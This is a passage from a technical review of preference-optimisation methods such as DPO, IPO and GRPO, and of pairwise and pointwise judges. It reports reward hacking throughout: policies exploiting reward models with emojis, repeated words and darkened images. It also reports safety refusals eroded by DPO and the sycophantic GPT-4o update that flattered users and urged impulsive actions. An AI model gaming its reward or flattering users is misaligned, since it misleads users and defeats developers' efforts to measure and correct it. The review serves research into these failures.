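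Rafailov and colleagues add a second, token-level explanation. A language model's choice of the next token implies an estimate of how good the possible continuations are, including continuations absent from the data. When β is small, this estimate is close to the value of the best continuation, so overestimating one continuation can make the model more likely to choose the tokens that lead to it. They offer this as an interpretation and do not test it separately.

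### Why the built-in penalty weakens

The quadratic term in a direct alignment loss acts like a KL penalty when the policy is near the reference policy. Nguyen and colleagues examine what happens as the policy moves away from the reference while the data stay fixed.

Let a(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so that h = a(y) − a(y'). If the two responses are independent draws from the reference policy, the average of ½h² is the variance of a(y) over those draws. This variance measures how unevenly the log-probabilities have changed and does not depend on their average change. If every response in the dataset became e¹⁰ times less likely, the penalty would be zero, even though nearly all the probability would have moved to other text.

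As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues weight each comparison by the product of the ratios π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for its two responses, and limit extreme weights. This greatly reduced over-optimisation in their experiments. The result is consistent with their diagnosis but does not establish it, because the weights also shrink as the dataset's responses become less likely. Training then slows automatically, which has much the same effect as stopping it early.

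*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a different explanation, in which the loss flattens as margins grow and stops constraining the policy. This may contribute to DPO's decline, but it doesn't explain why IPO policies can decline too, since IPO's squared loss does not flatten in this way.

### When preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probabilities of both responses in a pair often fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. A model can improve even while this happens.

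Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to 1,000 possible responses, and training moves all the probability to the best 100. If the dataset contains random pairs of these responses, the better response in a pair is among the best 100 only 19% of the time. The other 81% of preferred responses become less likely, even though the policy has improved greatly.

Rafailov and colleagues give a more general reason. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble draws from π_ref. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

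E_{π_ref}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. When they plotted win rates against the square root of this quantity with its sign reversed, quality again rose and then fell. Some loss of probability is therefore normal, and even necessary for improvement, but a large loss goes with worse summaries.

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. They tested the simplest case, in which a model answers a single prompt with a single token. After one pass of training on the preferred answers, they applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. For representative pairs, the table shows the largest average fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, and notable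 tokens with a different meaning that gained probability.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
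| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" without a capital. When they had similar meanings, it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

The cause is how a model scores tokens. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. Training on one pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Razin and colleagues prove that the tokens whose vectors align best with this difference gain the most.

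Training a model to prefer No to Never, a more emphatic refusal, can make it more likely to answer Yes. In a one-dimensional example, Yes is at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2, so No minus Never is +1, which points towards Yes. If the model initially gives No a probability of 80%, and Yes and Never 10% each, then by the time the margin of No over Never reaches 2, No has fallen to 13% and Yes has risen to 87%. IPO with β = 0.1 would not prevent this, since its target margin is 5.

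For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let H(y) be the sum of these state vectors over the tokens of y. The score is

H(y_w) · H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖²,

and a higher value predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. They tested it by training three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. The ranking by score matched the severity of displacement exactly, and pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

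### A safety failure from similar pairs

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them.

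The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out requests. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop. The refusal rate also fell when the models were trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with none.

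This is over-optimisation in practice, because the loss improved while the models became worse at the one thing they were being trained to do. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where many answers are acceptable.

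Other studies support using pairs that differ clearly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model improved more as the quality gap within pairs grew, until the gains levelled off. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the training of a family of open models, reports that further imitation of a stronger model's responses hurt performance, but that pairing the same responses with worse ones and training with DPO helped. However, in experiments by Tang and colleagues, widening the difference between the two responses did not help when neither came from the starting model.

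### Online and offline data

If the decline comes from responses missing from the data, comparisons of the policy's own latest responses should help. Tang and colleagues tested this by training policies offline and online with the same IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold standard and relabelled four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these comparisons. For online training, the researchers first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same comparisons, then used it to label pairs of new responses from the current policy.

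Online training generally gave better quality than offline training at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage.

Online training did not eliminate over-optimisation. Policies trained online also lost quality at high divergence, and the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Online training in this form reintroduces a learned proxy, with errors that a policy can exploit.

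Missing responses explain only part of why offline training does worse than online training. Tang and colleagues saved every comparison from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The offline data now had the same coverage as the online data, but the results barely improved except on the chat dataset. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The timing of the comparisons therefore seems to matter. In online training, when a bad response becomes likely, it soon appears in a comparison, and the next steps can correct it. In a shuffled dataset, the same comparison may appear while the response is still rare, and have little effect on what the policy writes later.

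Offline training improved the starting model only slightly even when both responses in each pair came from the final, high-quality online policy. Results were better when at least one response came from the starting model. Such pairs are a practical compromise for developers who cannot train fully online, because they keep the data close to what the policy writes at first. Collecting a new dataset from time to time would keep the data close in later stages too.

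The pairwise form of the loss may add to the difficulty. Tang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate the better response in each pair. With this loss, online training still did better in most cases, but offline training on the shuffled online data now nearly matched it, so coverage explained most of the difference.

### Larger and more recent models

Using a larger policy reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 3 billion parameters, peak quality rose, but the peak came at a similar KL divergence and quality still declined after it. They also trained policies with 11 billion parameters and found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly with size. These results differ somewhat from those of Rafailov and colleagues, who found that larger models were clearly less prone to over-optimisation.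 KL divergences of models with different reference policies are not strictly comparable, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model to score summaries. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the regularised versions they tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as the divergence grew. χPO, which adds a stronger penalty on large increases in probability, was an exception. Kruzhilov's 2026 experiments with Qwen3-4B, described earlier, are consistent with this. Two policies had nearly equal DPO loss, but the one further from the reference had a much lower win rate.

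The rise and fall appears across several model families, datasets and judges, with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and with both online and offline data. The exact peak varies, so a KL divergence or number of steps that is safe in one experiment may not be safe in another. None of these studies traces the curve for a policy above 11 billion parameters, and leading developers now train far larger models. The trend with size suggests that the decline would be later or gentler in those models, but nothing in the experiments implies that scale alone would prevent it.

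## Scores or win rates as the reward in reinforcement learning

In online training, a trained model usually judges the new responses, either one at a time or in pairs. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. A pointwise judge gives that number directly, but developers have to convert a pairwise judge's verdicts into one, usually a win rate.

### Separate and joint scoring

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trains chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues trained a pointwise judge and a pairwise judge from the same starting model. The pointwise judge is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The pairwise judge takes both responses, y and y', as input and outputs a single number s(y, y'), and σ(s) is its estimate of the probability that y is better. They trained it with the usual logistic loss, with s in place of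 the difference between two scores.

The order of the two responses can affect s. Nie and colleagues put the better response first or second at random during training, so the judge can't learn that the winner always comes first. That still doesn't guarantee the same verdict when the order changes. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, guarantee it by running both orders and combining them:

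P(y ≻ y') = σ( ( s(y, y') − s(y', y) ) / 2 ).

Swapping the responses only flips the sign inside the brackets, so the two probabilities add up to one. Their judge compares pictures of vehicles in computer-generated driving videos.

The formula still allows cycles, which a pointwise judge can't produce, whatever mistakes it makes. If the expression inside σ is 2 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, each response beats the next with a probability of 88%. All three responses have the same win rate, so the policy learns nothing from them, as with IPO. Learning nothing is sensible if people's preferences really are cyclic, but it wastes the data if the judge has made a mistake.

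### Which judge is more accurate

The table shows the percentage of the time each kind of judge picked the response labelled as better. The two judges in each row started from the same model and were trained on the same data.

| Task | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies on which three raters agreed | 70.6–71.0 | 72.1–72.9 |
| Vehicles in generated driving videos | 91 | 95 |
| RM-Bench (text with subtle errors or differences in style) | 79.6 | 84.3 |
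| JudgeBench (hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code) | 74.6 | 71.1 |

The ranges in the first row cover three versions of Meta's training data, and the pairwise judge was ahead by 1.5 to 2 points in each.

The driving result is harder to interpret, partly because no person labelled the pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the video generator less guidance in some runs and counted the resulting vehicles as worse. They also limited the pointwise scores to between 0 and 1. Two scores can then differ by at most 1, so the model's predicted preference can never exceed σ(1), about 73%, and training keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1. This leaves little room for the middle of the data's three quality levels. Some of the four-point gap may come from this restriction.

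For the two text benchmarks, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained 32-billion-parameter judges on 21,000 human comparisons. Averaged over both benchmarks, the pairwise judge in the table scored 77.7% and the pointwise judge 77.1%. Both write their evaluations as text. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which outputs only a score, reached 71.6% on the same data. Writing an evaluation first therefore mattered much more than whether the judge saw one response or two. Averaging eight scores per response raised the pointwise judge to 84.8% on RM-Bench and 77.7% on JudgeBench, partly by breaking ties, but took eight times as many evaluations.

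Training a pointwise judge of this kind from comparisons brings back the problem of unbounded margins. Song and colleagues sampled several evaluations of the preferred response and several of the rejected one. When the reward was the score gap passed through the logistic function, the scores spread further apart until training collapsed. Rewarding each evaluation only for falling on the correct side of the other group's average worked better. *Think Before You Score* reports the same drift to extreme scores in an image judge, and a similar remedy, a reward that stops growing once the gap reaches a set size.

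### The cost of comparisons

A reinforcement-learning step typically generates a group of G responses to each prompt. The table gives the number of judge calls per prompt.

| Method | Calls | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | G | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each response with one fixed response | G | 8 | 16 |
| Split the group into separate pairs, judge both orders | G | 8 | 16 |
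| Compare all pairs, one order | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 240 |

How much longer pairwise judging takes depends on the judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compared each pair of images in only one order while training an image generator. For a step with four prompts and 16 images each, judging took only 22 seconds because many comparisons ran in parallel, while scoring the images separately took 5 seconds. Judges that write long evaluations are slower. When Song and colleagues replaced a pairwise judge with their pointwise one, judging time fell from 560 to 210 seconds per step. The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning.

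*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a version of the method that takes less compute because it compares responses in separate pairs. If the verdict changes when the order of the two responses is swapped, the pair counts as a tie and is left out of training. This removes unreliable verdicts, but a good response paired with a better one still gets the same negative reward as a bad response.

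Comparing every response with one fixed response, or *anchor*, gives each response its own score again, which rules out cycles. But if the policy becomes much better than the anchor, every response wins and the verdicts no longer distinguish between them.

### Group-relative training

Most of these experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO normally trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces responses that do better than predicted. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. In its original form, it gives response i the *advantage*

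A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards ).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the steps small, it limits how much each update can change a response's probability and usually adds a KL penalty.

GRPO makes rewards relative even with a pointwise judge, because it subtracts the mean score of the group of responses to a prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes anything that shifts every score in the group equally. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, so doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged. This preserves only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores in a group, which win rates also remove.

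Wang and colleagues calculate the win rate within the group:

w_i = ( number of other responses that response i beats ) / ( G − 1 ),

and use w_i in place of r_i. This estimates the average win rate p(y ≻ μ) with the current policy as μ, which is also the reward in the self-play form of Nash learning.

Using win rates within a group as the reward makes progress harder to monitor. If every comparison has one winner, the group's average win rate is always one half, so the average reward can't rise however much the policy improves. Developers need a fixed baseline to see progress. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare each new version's videos with the original model's. But they use the same judge for this as for training, so a rising win rate against the original doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

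### The experiments with images

Wang and colleagues propose using win rates to fix what they call *illusory advantage*. Pointwise judges often give similar images nearly identical scores. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then magnifies trivial differences, which Wang and colleagues believe drives the policy to exploit quirks of the judge.

In the experiments, FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, was trained on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. With HPSv2, a pointwise judge, the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160 even as the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, another pointwise judge, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and failed sooner, as the explanation predicts, but two judges are too few to establish a trend. Training on win rates from a pairwise judge produced neither defect.

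That comparison changes the judge as well as the type of reward, so the key ablation keeps the judge fixed. Wang and colleagues ranked the images in each group by UnifiedReward's scores and trained on the resulting win rates. The drift towards dark images became much weaker. The table shows the results on two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts, and on two automatic measures of image quality not used in training.

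| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the main reason training became stable. The ablation changed only the objective, so it supports an effect, but the measured benefit is small. Converting the scores to win rates accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench, and the rest came with the new judge. The evidence on darkness consists of example images. The damage doesn't show up in the automatic measures, since the model trained on raw scores beats the starting model on all of them.

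In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. This provides little evidence about resistance to over-optimisation, because random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, whereas a judge's bias towards dark images always pushes in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a pointwise reward in their driving simulator, in five scenarios with 200 training steps each. The published examples show better vehicles with the pairwise reward. Zhang and colleagues, too, changed the judge as well as the type of reward.

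### Whether small gaps explain the benefit

Wang and colleagues base their argument on a formula in which the size of an update is proportional to 1/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's scores. But the formula also multiplies 1/σ_r by each score's distance from the mean. When scores cluster more tightly, those distances shrink in proportion to σ_r, so the two effects cancel.

Four close scores show what actually happens:

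| Score | Normalised score | Win rate | Normalised win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.701 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.702 | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.709 | 1.70 | 1 | 1.34 |

Scores of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 would give the same normalised values. Tightly clustered scores therefore still produce updates of ordinary size. The problem is that a group with only trivial differences counts as much as a group with large ones. Win rates don't solve this, and they magnify the smallest gaps, so the normalised values of the first two responses are 0.89 apart instead of 0.28. The third response's value changes from negative to positive, so training makes it more likely instead of less likely.

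Win rates limit the advantage an outlier can get. With normalised scores, a response that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of 8 and 3.9 for a group of 16. With win rates and no ties, the largest possible advantage is √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)), which is 1.5 and 1.6 for the same groups and stays below √3 (about 1.73) for any group size. If the policy occasionally produces a very dark image that gets an exceptional score, win rates weaken the push towards that image. They don't remove the judge's bias, because the darkest image still ranks first. The weaker push could explain the result of the ablation, and capping the normalised scores while keeping everything else the same would be a simple way to test this conjecture.

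*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that over-optimisation doesn't require division by a small spread. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation, and their policies still over-optimised on both tasks they studied.

Developers can filter out near-ties. Zhang and colleagues count a win only when the judge's probability exceeds 85%, so when two responses are similar, neither gets a win. Nie and colleagues filter earlier, by choosing training prompts on which the scores vary widely. They had first tried choosing prompts with low average scores, as a sign of difficulty. But those scores depended on things like conversation length, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

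### Tests on text

Results for language models are mixed. *GOPO* (2026) is closest to the image ablation because it keeps one pointwise reward model and replaces its scores with ranks. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained to follow instructions, ranks led to a higher average reward throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts, and to better benchmark scores at earlier checkpoints. This shows faster learning but not protection from over-optimisation, since both methods aim to raise the proxy reward.

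The developers of Beam, an open-weight language model, tried several kinds of reward and chose pairwise verdicts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge compares each answer with an anchor and rates it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. All the answers to a prompt appear in the same position, so any bonus for being first or second cancels within the group. Pointwise scores did worse, and within each group they covered only about a quarter of the available range.

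Squeezing the quality scores into a narrower range should not matter by itself if training rescales the rewards. But Beam's reward also includes a fixed penalty for length, which weighs about four times as much when the quality scores span a quarter of the range, so rewards with a predictable spread are more practical. The developers also tried using the judge's raw preference strength as the reward, and found that it was close to the maximum even when differences in quality were small or non-existent. Having the judge read responses together is therefore not enough to prevent small differences from having large effects. This agrees with the earlier finding that AI judges give too much weight to style when they compare responses.

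Song and colleagues found no advantage for pairwise judges in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from the web, using different judges to provide the reward, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard exam questions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with their pointwise judge, a better result than with one of the two pairwise judges they tried. When they averaged four scores per response, so that judging took about as much compute as with the pairwise judges, accuracy rose to 56.6%, higher than with either pairwise judge. The judges came from different research groups and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The results do show that a good pointwise judge can match or beat pairwise ones in training, at least where questions have correct answers.

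### A deployed system: CharacterFlywheel

Nie and colleagues train Meta's chatbots on the pointwise judge's scores and evaluate new versions with both judges. If a policy exploits an error in the pointwise judge, the pairwise judge may not make the same error. This check offers limited protection because both judges are trained on the same preference data and may share its biases.

They released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Version 12 was unsuccessful. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) hardly changed, and engagement depth (how much they used them)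 fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% with the previous version. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation of the reward model, and now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, with 65% as the limit. The gap between the two sets of conversations supports their diagnosis. But successive versions differ in their data and training as well as in how strongly they were optimised, so we can't identify the cause from one version's failure. The 65% limit is based on a handful of releases. Engagement is itself only a proxy for what is good for users.

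Controlled experiments within the same project give better evidence about causes. One compared two models with the same starting point and training data but different losses. GRPO raised the breadth of engagement by 1.52% over an online version of DPO, and Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO gains from using the scores of all the responses. In another experiment, they removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The reward model couldn't have been rewarding emojis directly, so they conclude that the policy copied and amplified a habit from earlier turns in the conversations.

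Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, but decided not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, and rarely for a useful clarifying question. The frequency of thumbs-ups also depends on the type of conversation, so a model can predict the label without assessing the response. Meta uses these predictions only to help select examples for supervised training.

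### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with such data. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

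OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it added that the update introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are pointwise labels, like those KTO uses, but this case is weak evidence against pointwise labels in general. The update added the thumbs data as a signal alongside other changes, so withdrawing the update linked the behaviour only to the update as a whole. Only a training run that left out the thumbs data and kept everything else could show how much that data contributed. OpenAI's staff know more about the update than outsiders do, so their diagnosis deserves weight, but they made it after the fact.

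Comparisons might not have helped either, because people who enjoy flattery in the moment can choose the flattering answer from a pair as easily as they can give it a thumbs-up. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the case, offline evaluations missed the problem and some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users evaluated it positively in A/B tests.

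### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues leave the scalar reward in place and correct it as the policy finds ways to exploit it. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model examines 32 recent responses every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes each as a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new response for the habits on the list. The reward becomes

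r(x, y) − λ · ( number of listed habits in y ),

with λ = 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when the policy no longer triggers it.

Tests of the method used a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling conversations and short stories. The table shows scores on an external benchmark for each task, and the average reward-model score late in training.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Reward-model score |
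|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, training ended with a higher reward-model score but lower quality. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Each habit may be harmless in one response, and a reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect that the policy repeats it everywhere. A pairwise judge has nearly the same limitation, because when both stories contain "galactic", it has no basis for marking either down.

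The model that proposed the penalties also scored the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but the advantage held when two other models did the scoring.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred response avoided the habits and the rejected one showed at least one of them, added these to the original 30,000, and retrained. Accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy over-optimised again, mostly through new habits. Letting the policy continue its own conversations, so that the reward model's input included any repetition, didn't prevent the decline either.

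Even with the penalties, quality falls slightly after its peak, and the method can only respond to a habit once it has appeared in several responses. It also relies on a language model to detect the problem, so an error that the model judges to be good work would not be penalised.
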